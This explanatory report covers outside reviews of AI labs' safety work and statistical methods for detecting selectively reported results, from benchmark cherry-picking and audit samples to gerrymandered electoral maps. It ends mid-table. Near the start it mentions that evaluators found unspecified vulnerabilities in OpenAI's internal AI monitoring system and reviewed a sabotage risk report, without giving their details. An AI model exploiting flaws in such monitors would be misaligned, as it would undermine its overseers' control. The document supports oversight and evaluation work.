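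OpenAI set stricter terms for a pilot review of its internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were accompanied on site and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They assessed the system as it stood on July 21, although OpenAI was expanding it during the review. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI later said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

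| Review in 2026 | What the evaluators could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report | Whatever Anthropic did not veto or redact (it redacted nothing) |
| Anthropic, automated research | Extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Their main conclusions, and whether these depended on redacted evidence |
| OpenAI, monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI had redacted |

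OpenAI itself received a 61-page report. Readers who know that important evidence is missing can treat a conclusion with caution, but the ban on revealing redactions in the OpenAI pilot meant they could not tell whether a gap in the summary was the evaluators' choice or the company's. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Mother Jones notes that outside audits are beginning to appear in state laws and agreements with the White House, but that companies still decide how much access to give. Personal ties are also a concern. While working on the study of Anthropic's research, one author received a job offer from the company and turned it down. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR says that,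 to limit such pressures, it takes no money from AI labs and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

Evaluators can also ask about what they are not allowed to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. The answers came from OpenAI, so they were not independent evidence. METR had stronger evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic gave it both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so it could compare what the public would read with what the company had written.

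## Can an outsider tell that the tests were chosen for their results?

An outsider who sees only the published results usually cannot tell. It is easier to tell if the outsider also knows how many tests the developer ran, can run new ones, or can inspect the full set of records behind an audit. Even then, statistics can at most show that the published results are unusually good compared with some larger set, not why the developer chose them.

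### Only the published results

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that sellers would reveal bad news about their products even if no law required it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the reasoning. The firm with the best news publishes it, so buyers conclude that the silent firms have something worse. The firm with the second-best news then publishes too, to distinguish itself from the rest, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every firm has published.

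Suppose everyone knows that every developer has run a benchmark, and that scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 are equally likely. If nobody published, readers would expect each developer to have scored 50, the average, so developers with 60 or 80 would gain by publishing. Once they did, readers would expect the rest to have scored 30, the average of 20 and 40, so developers with 40 would publish too. Readers could then conclude that any developer who hadn't published scored 20.

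If readers of AI evaluations could reason this way, leaving out bad results would achieve nothing. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for the argument: disclosure must cost nothing, and buyers must know that the seller always has the information. AI benchmarks don't meet the second. Developers featured 231 different benchmarks in 2025, and no reader would assume that each developer had run them all.

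In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed that bad results can stay hidden when readers are unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose half of the developers never ran the benchmark, and their models would also have averaged 50. Developers with scores of 20 or 40 can now hide among them. Two thirds of the silent developers have no score and one third have a bad one, so a careful reader would rate a silent developer's model at about 43. A developer with 40 does better by saying nothing, and one with 60 does better by publishing. Readers underestimate the models that were never tested by about seven points on average, because they can't tell them apart from the ones with hidden bad scores.

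Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, extends this to large sets of results. In Gao's model, a sender can drop results but cannot invent any, and readers do not know how many there were originally. Suppose strong AI models solve 80% of tasks and weak ones solve 50%. A developer runs a weak model on 1,000 tasks, of which it solves 500, and leaves out 375 of the failures. The remaining 625 results show an 80% success rate, the same as a strong model's complete results on 625 tasks.

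A reader who knew about the 1,000 tasks would assume that the missing 375 were failures and arrive at the correct figure of 50%. Gao proves that deception disappears in this way as readers become certain how much data the sender has. Developers could help readers considerably by publishing the number of tests they ran, even if they kept some scores secret.

Readers' uncertainty about whether tests were chosen for their results helps developers with weak models and a lot of data to choose from, and hurts those with strong models and little data. The second group publishes everything, but readers discount its results because a weaker competitor could have produced the same ones by selection.

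Gao assumes that readers are perfectly rational and know how common each amount of data is. Real readers may be easier to mislead. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants played researchers who could manipulate a sample and others played evaluators who judged the results. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

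### The best of a known number

A reader who knows how many results the developer chose from can sometimes learn more from the best results than from the same number picked at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when this is true.

Suppose a model's scores vary around its true ability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. One random score will typically be off by about 10 points. The best of ten scores is 15.4 points too high on average, but it varies less from one set of ten to the next, with a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. A reader who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract 15.4 and get a better estimate than a random score would give.

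This depends on the scores following a bell curve or something similar. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which a few scores land far above the rest, the best of ten varies about 24% more than a single random score, and selection makes the reader worse off. How the developer selects also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, even with a bell curve, if a developer publishes only scores above a fixed cut-off, a published score is less informative than a random one.

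The theory fits some examinations well. Candidates for certain French teaching posts draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer, and the examiners know that there were two. Readers of an AI company's announcement seldom know how many scores the company chose from. If they assume that a score is the best of ten when it is the best of 100, they will overestimate the model by almost ten points.

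Di Tillio and colleagues also consider readers who cannot see how many results there were but work it out from the sender's costs and incentives. To do this for an AI company, outsiders would need to know what testing costs the company and how much it gains from a higher score.

### When the number of tests is known

Komiyama and Maehara, who calculated how easily a developer could make a useless method look significant, also proposed a conservative p-value that allows for the worst possible selection of tests. It is the probability that a useless method's best results would look at least as good as the published ones.

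A computer can estimate the conservative p-value by simulation. If a developer has published results for 20 of 40 datasets, the computer draws 40 gains from a bell curve centred on zero, averages the best 20, and repeats this many thousands of times. The conservative p-value is the share of these averages that equal or exceed the published one. The best 20 of 40 useless results have an average gain of 0.78 and a standard p-value of about 0.0002, but their conservative p-value is about 0.5, because about half of the simulated averages are at least as high.

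This protection makes the test miss many real gains. With 20 of 40 datasets, the average gain must reach about 1.08 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.37 in the standard test. Suppose a new method has a real gain of 0.5 standard deviations and its developer publishes results for a random 20 of the 40 datasets. The standard test would detect the gain 72% of the time, and the conservative one less than 1% of the time.

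If a developer with the same method published only its best 20 datasets, it would pass the conservative test about 85% of the time. Applying the test to everyone would therefore punish honest developers and give them a reason to start selecting datasets by their results.

The reader also needs to know how many datasets the developer chose from. If its 20 datasets were the best of 100, a useless method's results on them would average about 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and would nearly always pass a conservative test based on a pool of 40.

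A reader who does not know the pool size can turn the calculation around and ask how large the pool would have to be for selection alone to explain the result. For an average gain of 0.78 on 20 datasets, the answer is 40. For an average gain of 2, it is roughly 350. If only 60 suitable datasets exist, selecting among them is not a plausible explanation for the second result. (The developer could still have tried many settings on each dataset, which would enlarge the pool.)

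These figures also depend on the reader knowing how much the gains vary across all the datasets. Selected results vary less than the full set. In the example of the best 20 out of 40, a reader who estimated the variation from the published datasets would get about 0.6 standard deviations instead of 1. Komiyama and Maehara found that false claims were easier to make, and harder to detect, when the variation had to be estimated.

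### Running fresh tests

Komiyama and Maehara's preferred remedy is an inspector who draws new datasets at random, runs the method on them and compares the results with the published ones. The inspector calculates

*z* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *m*₁ is the average gain on the *n*₁ published datasets and *m*₂ is the average gain on the *n*₂ new ones, both in standard deviations. If the developer reported an average of 0.8 on 20 datasets and the inspector finds an average of 0 on 20 new ones, *z* is 2.5. If the published datasets were a fair sample, a difference that large would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

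The inspector's own sample is also subject to luck, so a single inspection can fail. If a developer had published the best 20 of 40 useless results, an inspector using a 5% threshold would catch it about 80% of the time with 20 new datasets and about 96% of the time with 100. If the developer had published the best five of ten and the inspector tried only five new datasets, the inspector would catch it about 30% of the time.

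Testing everything is simpler when the pool is small. Models A and B tied over ten task families, but A's developer published the five in which A led by 20 points. If an inspector drew five new families with an average lead of zero, *z* would be only 1.3, too low to be significant. Running all ten original families would reveal the tie without a significance test.

A developer could try to escape inspection by exaggerating only slightly, because even a tiny average gain becomes statistically significant in the standard test if there are enough datasets. Komiyama and Maehara therefore also require the published gain to exceed a minimum margin by a significant amount. This margin can shrink as the number of datasets grows, halving when the number quadruples.

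They simulated a case in which the developer publishes 10 of 30 datasets, with a margin of 0.5 standard deviations. The inspector caught the biased selections more than 90% of the time. The margin also burdened honest developers less than the conservative p-value did, as the following calculation for the same case illustrates.

| Requirement | Average gain needed, in standard deviations | Chance that an honest developer with a real gain of 1 passes |
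|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.52 | 94% |
| Margin of 0.5, plus inspection | 1.02 | 47% |
| Conservative p-value | About 1.5 | About 7% |

Komiyama and Maehara also tested the inspector on their real example, in which picking five datasets out of 66 made logistic regression look better than boosted trees. In each of 1,000 trials, they gave the inspector five datasets drawn at random from the 66, and the inspector detected the biased selection in 959. Five datasets were enough because the selection was extreme. A developer that dropped only the half of the datasets with its worst results would be much harder to catch with a sample of five.

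New tests can reveal problems that repeating the old ones would miss. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) checked eleven recent methods for training models with differential privacy, which add random noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any individual in its data. When they repeated the original experiments, they got results consistent with the published ones for all eleven methods, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvements when they changed the dataset or the type of model.

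This does not mean that the creators of the other four methods picked their datasets for the results. Bao and Bindschaedler found that the disappointing methods had problems such as a narrow range of test tasks or results from only one run. The added noise makes a single run especially unreliable, but this kind of training can take 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, so researchers have a practical reason to do few runs.

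An inspector can therefore detect that published results are unrepresentative, but needs other evidence to find out why. A model that had trained on the answers to the published tests would also do worse on new ones. If the developer claimed only that its method worked on certain kinds of data, the inspector should draw new tests only from those kinds.

### Missing scores from many developers

An outsider can look for patterns in what many developers leave out, rather than investigating just one. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for data in which some outcomes are missing because of how the cases were selected. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and loan officers may have turned down the riskiest applicants for reasons not in the records.

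Applied to benchmarks, Heckman's method uses two equations. One predicts whether a developer will publish a score, and the other predicts the score. Both leave something unexplained, and the correlation between the two unexplained parts is called *ρ*. If *ρ* is positive, developers are more likely to publish a score when it is better than expected. Published scores are then too high on average by

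*ρ* × *σ* × *φ*(*a*) / Φ(*a*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the score and Φ(*a*) is the probability of publication. As before, *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 10 points, the bias depends on how much developers publish:

| Probability of publication | *φ*(*a*) / Φ(*a*) | Average bias |
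|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 1.75 | 8.8 points |

If *ρ* is 1 and developers publish half of their scores, the bias is 0.8 standard deviations, the same as when a developer always publishes the better half of its scores.

Estimating *ρ* is difficult without the missing scores. A reliable estimate normally requires an instrument, which is a factor that affects whether developers publish a score but not the score itself. Suppose two conferences attract equally good work, but one allows longer papers. Authors with more space will report more benchmarks. If their average score is lower as a result, the authors with less space were probably leaving out their weaker results, and the size of the difference helps to determine *ρ*.

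Without an instrument, the same facts predict both publication and the score. For example, a strong model may have both more published results and higher scores. The method must then rely on the exact shape of the bell curve to separate selection from real ability, and a small departure from that shape can completely change the estimate.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data, for which the right answers were known. Where selection had removed the most cases, ordinary predictions were off by 0.44 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the unexplained variation. With an instrument, the Heckman correction reduced this error to 0.002. In a version of the simulation without an instrument, two forms of the correction left errors of 0.58 and 0.78.

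Howe also tried a common alternative, which gives extra weight to under-represented kinds of cases. This increased the error from 0.44 to 0.68, even though Howe supplied the exact probability of selection for every case. The few available cases of an under-represented kind were unusual, so giving them more weight made the bias worse.

Howe then applied Heckman's method to real benchmark results from Papers with Code, a public collection of published scores that closed in 2025. For each task, such as image recognition or translation, Howe used the eight datasets researchers reported most often. The equations used each method's performance on other datasets as a measure of its general ability and did not include an instrument.

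In 8 of 13 analyses, the estimate of *ρ* went to plus or minus 1, the most extreme values possible. This would mean that researchers' hidden reasons for publishing a score were perfectly correlated with the unexplained part of the score. Such extreme estimates are often a sign that the data do not contain enough information to estimate *ρ*. Some of the other estimates contradicted one another. One for image recognition was 0.87, which would mean that researchers strongly preferred to publish their better results, while one for machine translation was −0.90, which would mean that they preferred to publish their worse ones.

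Howe presents these figures as a warning about the method and draws no conclusion about how selective researchers are. Future work might use conference page limits and dataset release dates as instruments. Release dates seem promising because nobody can report a score on a benchmark that does not exist yet, though newer benchmarks may also be harder.

Even a reliable estimate of *ρ* would not show whether a gap in the table means that researchers hid a score or never ran the test. If they skip tests they expect to do badly on, *ρ* will be positive even though no unpublished score exists.

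### When a regulator has the full dataset

A regulator with access to all of a company's records can check whether the sample the company gave its auditor is representative. Suppose a hiring tool assessed 5,000 women and selected 35% of them. If the company chose 500 of these women at random for the auditor, the sample's selection rate would be between about 31% and 39% in 95% of cases. A rate of 42% would be hard to explain by chance.

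A sample can match the full records in one respect and differ in others, so *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses several measures that compare whole distributions.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | The largest gap between the shares of the sample and of the full data that fall below any given value |
| Wasserstein distance | How far the records would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other |
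| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How much the relative frequencies differ (it is infinite if the sample contains a kind of record that the full data lack) |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | The largest difference between the averages of the two sets over a broad family of functions of the records |

For most of these measures, the regulator needs to know how large a distance is normal. Lafargue and colleagues draw many random samples from the full data, each the same size as the company's sample, and calculate each one's distance from the full data. They flag the company's sample if it is farther from the full data than 95% of the random samples. Small random samples tend to differ more from the full data, so this method allows a small sample more distance.

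Using several tests catches more kinds of distortion but also produces more false alarms. If seven independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. Tests on the same records are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a regulator should still set a stricter threshold for each test before accusing a company.

A deliberately chosen sample can still pass such tests, although this is harder with larger samples. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors require large samples, combine several tests and not let the company choose the records freely. They also want auditors to be able to see the full dataset or request more samples whenever possible.

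A regulator that already has the full dataset can calculate the impact ratios directly, so it does not need the sample to find out how the tool treated applicants. Comparing the sample with the full dataset can instead show whether the company gave its auditor a misleading sample, provided the full dataset is complete.

### When an analyst can try many splits

Choosing how to divide a dataset can bias a result even if the analyst uses every record, as de Vos and Verberne showed with 1,000 splits of the same tweets. An outsider who sees only one split cannot tell how many others the analyst tried.

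*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that makes this much harder. The test examines whether an organisation could make an algorithm fairer without making it less accurate. The analyst uses one part of the data to find a better algorithm and the rest to test whether the improvement is real. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and reports the median p-value. The result counts as significant at the 5% level only if the median is below 0.025.

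The threshold is halved because p-values from the same data tend to rise and fall together. If there is no real improvement, each split has a 2.5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.025, so on average 2.5% of the splits will produce one. The median can be below 0.025 only if at least half of the p-values are. That cannot happen more than 5% of the time, because otherwise the average share of splits with p-values below 0.025 would exceed 2.5%. This 5% limit holds however closely the splits are related.

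Auerbach and colleagues consider an analyst who secretly repeats the whole procedure and reports the most favourable outcome. With a single split and a threshold of 0.05, ten independent attempts would give the analyst a 40% chance of a false positive. With the median of seven independent splits, a false positive would require at least four of the seven p-values to fall below 0.025 in the same attempt, which has a chance of about 1 in 78,000. An analyst who made 1,000 attempts would still have only about a 1.3% chance of getting one.

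Auerbach and colleagues prove that, for independent p-values, seven splits are enough to make the median procedure more resistant to manipulation than a single split at the 5% level. P-values from real splits are not independent, because the splits reuse the same data. In that case, they prove that the median is more resistant if there are enough splits and repeating the single-split test takes little enough effort to be worthwhile for the analyst, but they cannot say in general how many splits are needed. More splits will not correct the result if the whole dataset happens to be misleading.

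They tried the method on data from 48,784 patients at a US hospital that used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme automatically enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. Under the existing algorithm, enrolled Black patients had on average 1.2 to 1.6 more chronic illnesses than enrolled White patients, depending on the split. This suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. An alternative algorithm reduced the gap to between 0.1 and 0.4 illnesses and enrolled sicker patients of both races. All seven p-values were below 0.001, so choosing among those splits could not have reversed the conclusion.

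The analyst could still have changed the conclusion by choosing a different measure. In that analysis, an algorithm counted as more accurate if the patients it enrolled had more chronic illnesses. When Auerbach and colleagues used the patients' healthcare costs instead, they could no longer show that the hospital could make its algorithm fairer without making it less accurate.

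## How do statisticians test whether an electoral map was drawn to favour a party?

Outsiders can check an electoral map more thoroughly than a company's choice of tests, because past votes and the rules for drawing districts are public. Anyone with a computer can calculate who would have won under a different map with the same votes. In the United States, each district for the House of Representatives elects one member, and states redraw their districts after the census every ten years. Politicians commit partisan gerrymandering when they draw districts to benefit their own party.

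The choice of map can greatly change how many districts favour a party. Clark, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering*, show two plans for dividing Ohio, where Republicans have about 54% of the vote, into 15 districts. Thirteen districts lean Republican in one plan and eight in the other.

### Packing and cracking

A party that controls the map can pack its opponents' voters into a few districts, which they win by far more votes than they need. It can also crack them, spreading them over many districts that they narrowly lose. Suppose that parties A and B have 250 voters each in a state with five districts of 100 voters, and that B draws this map:

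| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 70 | 250 |
| Votes for B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 250 |
| A's wasted votes | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 20 | 200 |
| B's wasted votes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 50 |

Party A has half of the votes but wins only one of the five seats. Party B drew the map, packing 70 of A's voters into district 5 and cracking the other 180 across the other four districts. If A had drawn the map, it could have done the same to B and won four seats.

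The last two rows are the basis of the efficiency gap. A wasted vote is any vote for a losing candidate, or any vote for a winner beyond the 50 needed here. (Some versions count 51 as the number needed, which changes the result slightly.) The efficiency gap is the difference between the parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes:

(200 − 50) / 500 = 30%

If turnout is the same in every district, a party's advantage is also

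(*S* − ½) − 2(*V* − ½)

where *S* is its share of the seats and *V* its share of the votes. For B, that is 0.3 − 0, or 30% again. The researchers who introduced the measure suggested treating a gap of more than 8% as a sign of gerrymandering.

The mean-median difference uses only the district vote shares. Party A's average share is 50%, but its median share is 45%. A is therefore five points weaker in the middle district, which decides which party wins a majority of seats, than in the state as a whole.

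### What a single number can get wrong

Neither number shows that anybody meant to hurt A. If most of A's supporters lived in one city, a mapmaker who had never seen a voting record could produce the same table by keeping the city together in district 5. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2017), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, point out that Democrats often cluster in cities, to a degree that varies by state. In Pennsylvania in 2012, Republicans won 13 of the 18 House seats with 48.8% of the vote, against 50.2% for the Democrats. The shortcut formula gives an efficiency gap of about 24%, but it doesn't show how much of that gap is due to the mapmakers and how much to geography.

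The efficiency gap changes in large steps when there are few districts. With five districts, each seat that changes hands moves it by 20 points, even if only a couple of voters changed their votes. When the overall vote is tied, one party must still win at least three of the five seats, so the gap is at least 10% and every possible map fails the 8% threshold.

Other measures become unreliable in states where one party dominates. In October 2025, Utah's legislature passed a law that required congressional maps to meet two tests. One limited the mean-median difference to 2 points. The other, for partisan bias, added the same number of points to the weaker party's share in every district until the statewide vote was tied. A map passed only if each party would then win exactly half the seats.

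These tests can reward the map that is worse for the minority. Suppose that Democrats have 36% of the vote in a state with four districts of equal size:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in each district | 54%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 38%, 37%, 35%, 34% |
| Seats Democrats win | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-median difference | 6 points | 0 points |
| Seats Democrats would win in a tied election | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
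| Result under both Utah tests | Fail | Pass |
| Efficiency gap | 3% for Democrats | 22% for Republicans |

Map 1 fails as unfair to Democrats, although it gives them their only realistic chance of a seat. Map 2 passes because Democrats would win two seats in a tied election, but Utah's elections are not tied. Political scientists call this the Utah paradox. In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature* (2025), a judge of the Utah Third Judicial District Court temporarily blocked the law. She noted that only 6 of 10,000 maps drawn by computer without political data had a mean-median difference below 2 points. The legislature had not applied the partisan bias test to its own districts, which would have failed it.

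The efficiency gap gives a sensible result in this example, but it has a limit too. If a party wins every seat with more than 75% of the vote, the formula shows a gap in its opponents' favour.

### Comparing a map with thousands of others

Statisticians can allow for geography by comparing the map with others that divide the same voters in the same places. A map is admissible if it meets the stated rules, and an ensemble is a large collection of admissible maps that a computer has drawn without looking at how people vote. The ensemble test has four steps:

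1. Turn the legal rules into instructions for a computer. Districts usually have to be connected, roughly equal in population and reasonably compact, and a state may also require mapmakers to keep counties or towns whole.
2. Generate thousands of different maps that follow those rules.
3. Take the votes from past elections, precinct by precinct, and recount them under each map.
4. See where the enacted map falls among the results. If it gives one party more seats than 99% of the ensemble does, geography and the stated rules are unlikely to explain its advantage.

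The computer has to work with a sample because there are too many possible maps to list. Chikina and colleagues divided Pennsylvania into about 9,000 small areas. If equal population were the only rule, there would be roughly 10^10,000 ways to group them into 18 districts.

One way to draw a sample of maps is to start with any admissible map and change it at random. In the simplest method, the computer moves one small area on a boundary into the neighbouring district and keeps the change if the new map still follows the rules. Producing a much different map this way may take millions of steps. A faster method, called recombination, merges two neighbouring districts and randomly splits the merged area into two new ones.

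### The Wisconsin Assembly map

Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly (2017), in *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin*, used an ensemble to study the map that Wisconsin adopted in 2011 for its 99 state Assembly seats. They generated 19,184 maps and scored them on compactness, equal population, the number of split counties and compliance with the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The probability of drawing a map was proportional to e^(−*J*), where *J* was its total penalty on these criteria, so maps that followed the rules more closely came up more often. They discarded any map whose districts differed too much in population or that had too few districts with large Black or Hispanic populations.

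They then recounted the Assembly elections of 2012, 2014 and 2016 under every map. Many seats had only one party's candidate, so they estimated the missing votes from other races, such as those for president. This affected 27% of the wards in 2012 and nearly half in the two later elections.

In 2012, Republicans received almost exactly half of the vote and won 60 seats. Fewer than 1% of the maps in the ensemble gave a result further from the average. But in 2014 and 2016, when Republicans got more votes, the enacted map's results were typical of the ensemble. A test based only on those two elections would have missed the problem.

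To find out why, Herschlag and colleagues moved votes from one party to the other by the same percentage in every district. As the Republican share fell from 51% to 48%, the enacted map kept giving the party about 60 seats, while under most other maps it lost seats. The enacted map thus protected the Republican majority in exactly the elections where the party might have lost it. Across statewide results from 45% to 55%, over 99% of the ensemble favoured Republicans less than the enacted map did, whichever of the three elections the researchers started from.

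Herschlag and colleagues ranked the enacted map's districts from most Republican to most Democratic and compared each with the typical district of the same rank in the ensemble. The enacted map had unusually few Democratic voters in the middle districts and unusually many in districts that were already safely Democratic, which is what packing would produce.

Geography accounts for some of the Republican advantage. With the voting pattern of 2012, Republicans needed only 47% to 49% of the vote to win 50 seats on most of the maps in the ensemble. Wisconsin Democrats would therefore be at a disadvantage even if nobody had tried to hurt them. The ensemble maps already include that disadvantage, and the enacted map was extreme compared with them.

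The 99% figure applies to maps drawn with these penalties, not to all legal maps, and someone who gave more weight to keeping counties whole would get a different ensemble. Herschlag and colleagues partly checked this with 2,043 maps that also kept towns together, and the results looked the same. They also looked the same with a larger ensemble of 84,500 maps. But every map in the main ensemble was more compact than the enacted one, so the enacted map's less compact districts could explain some of the difference.

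### When has the computer run long enough?

A computer that generates maps by making small changes to the previous one must take enough steps that its results no longer depend on the starting map, just as a person must shuffle a deck enough times that every order is about equally likely. Mathematicians know how many shuffles a deck needs, but nobody knows how many steps a realistic electoral map needs. Nobody has even proved that small changes can turn any admissible map into any other. Researchers run the process for a long time and check that the results have stopped changing, but they may still have missed a large group of maps.

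Chikina, Frieze and Pegden found a way to calculate a p-value without knowing the answer. The analyst starts from the enacted map, makes a number of small random changes fixed in advance, and scores every map along the way on some measure of partisan advantage. If the enacted map is among the most extreme share *ε* of the maps visited, the p-value is at most

√(2*ε*)

The test works because few maps can be much more extreme than almost everything around them. The random process must be reversible, meaning that in the long run a sequence of maps is as likely to appear backwards as forwards. If somebody had picked the enacted map at random from all the admissible ones, the probability of finding it so extreme on its own walk would be at most √(2*ε*), however short the walk.

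If the enacted map is among the most extreme fraction *ε* of the maps on the walk, the p-value is √(2*ε*). It would be *ε* if the maps were independent random draws, but each map resembles the one before, and a walk can drift steadily away from where it began. Chikina and colleagues proved that, in some processes, the starting point has the lowest score in about one in 2,500 walks of a million steps, rather than one in a million. To get a p-value of 0.05, the enacted map must be among the most extreme 1 in 800 of the maps visited, and for 0.001, the most extreme 1 in 2 million.

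Computers can make small changes so quickly that this is affordable. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2018), in *An analysis of the Act 43 Wisconsin Assembly district map*, applied the test to the map that Herschlag and colleagues had studied. They visited about a trillion maps and calculated each one's efficiency gap from the 2012 presidential votes. In one run, only 2.7 in every 100 million had a gap as large as the enacted map's. The p-value is therefore at most

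√(2 × 0.000000027) ≈ 0.0002

In this run, the computer split no county that the enacted map had kept whole, left the seven districts with non-white majorities unchanged, and limited the total length of the boundaries. The looser shapes of the enacted districts are therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result. Other versions of the rules gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0008.

The same test gave p-values between about 0.00025 and 0.0000008 for Pennsylvania's congressional map, depending on the rules and the measure. Chikina and colleagues used the mean-median difference as one measure, despite its weaknesses, because they only needed to compare the map with others that divide the same voters, not to identify a gerrymander from that measure alone.

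As with a choice of benchmarks, a low p-value does not prove intent, because it could also come from a legitimate aim that the analyst left out of the rules. Pennsylvania's real map, for example, split fewer rural counties than one of the computer's maps. But an innocent explanation also has to account for why almost any small change to the boundaries would have reduced one party's advantage.

### How extreme, and how certain?

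The p-value from this test combines how unusual the map is with how sure the analyst can be. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) separated the two in *Separating Effect from Significance in Markov Chain Tests*. They consider how often each admissible map would be among the most extreme fraction *ε* of maps on many random walks started from it. A map is an (*ε*, *α*)-outlier if this frequency is in the top fraction *α* across all admissible maps, so *α* describes how unusual the map is.

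The analyst then runs *m* separate walks from the enacted map. If it is not an (*ε*, *α*)-outlier, the probability that it will be among the most extreme *ε* on all of them is at most

(2*ε*/*α*)^(*m*/2)

Suppose an analyst claims that a map is among the most fragile 1 in 10,000, with *ε* set at one in a million. If the map is extreme on all four walks, the p-value is at most 0.02², or 0.0004. With ten walks, the bound falls to about 3 in a billion. The extra walks make the analyst more certain of the same claim. Extra walks were of little use in the older test because they could not reduce the chance that a randomly picked map was unusual to begin with.

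An analyst could cheat by running the walks first and then choosing the values of *ε* and *α* that gave the most impressive result. Chikina and colleagues suggest using a few trial walks to choose the values and then discarding those walks. Alternatively, the analyst can decide beforehand to set *ε* from the walk on which the map looked least extreme.

They also found that the statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford had published a more sensitive test in 1989. It uses two walks from the same map, divides the steps between them at random, and gives a p-value of *ε* instead of √(2*ε*). Chikina and colleagues still wanted a test that was easier to interpret, because judges or voters may rely on the result.

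### How often the test catches a rigged map

A test that rarely flags honestly drawn maps could still miss most of the dishonest ones, so Clark and colleagues measured how often the 2019 test detects maps that are known to be biased. They had a computer gerrymander North Carolina's 13 congressional districts, using votes from the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. In one method, the computer mostly accepted random changes that increased a party's advantage. In the other, it made five random changes, kept the most biased of the resulting maps, and repeated the process from that map.

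They tested random samples of 100 of these maps, with 32 walks of 200,000 steps from each map. They set *ε* at 0.001 and *α* at 0.05, so the test flagged a map if it was among the most extreme 0.1% on at least 16 of the 32 walks. The results depended almost entirely on the measure of bias:

| Measure | Share of biased maps detected |
|---|---|
| Partisan Gini (average unfairness over all possible statewide vote shares) | 98% |
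| Efficiency gap | 76% |
| Mean-median difference | 62% |
| Number of safe seats | 10% |
| Partisan bias | 0.5% |

The test's results were similar whichever party the map favoured and whichever election supplied the votes. The test flagged 2% of unbiased maps when it used the efficiency gap and none when it used the other measures.

The two measures that performed worst can take only a few values. If a computer moves one precinct across a boundary, the number of safe seats usually stays the same, so a biased map ties with most of its neighbours and does not look extreme. Clark and colleagues think this may explain the poor results. Extending the walks beyond a few thousand steps did not help much.

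Despite these figures, a party that maximised its safe seats might still be caught. The study scored each map only on the measure that the computer had exploited to create it, and a map with too many safe seats might also have a suspicious efficiency gap. Some of the sampled maps may also have come from early in the computer's search, when its maps were only slightly biased. Still, an analyst who uses a measure such as partisan bias and finds nothing suspicious learns almost nothing about the map.

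### What courts have done with the evidence

In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the congressional map that Chikina and colleagues had tested as an unconstitutional gerrymander. An expert witness had presented the √*ε* test in the case. A researcher who helped develop the 2019 version has also used these methods in North Carolina's courts.

The US Supreme Court closed the federal courts to partisan gerrymandering cases in 2019, when it ruled five to four in *Rucho v. Common Cause* that federal judges have no legal standard for deciding how much partisan advantage is too much. In Newsmax's *How the Supreme Court Fueled a Gerrymandering Arms Race* (2026), Nick Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor who opposes the ruling, blames it for the rush to redraw maps before the 2026 elections. Better statistics would not have changed the outcome, since an analyst can measure how unusual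 a map is but can't determine the legal limit. State courts can still hear these cases under state law.

Utah is the most detailed recent example. In 2018 its voters banned maps that unduly favour a party and required the use of the best available statistical methods. In October 2025 the legislature adopted a congressional map with four Republican districts, known as Map C. The two sides' experts compared it with different ensembles:

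| Ensemble | Maps | Times a map divided a county | Other problems the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|
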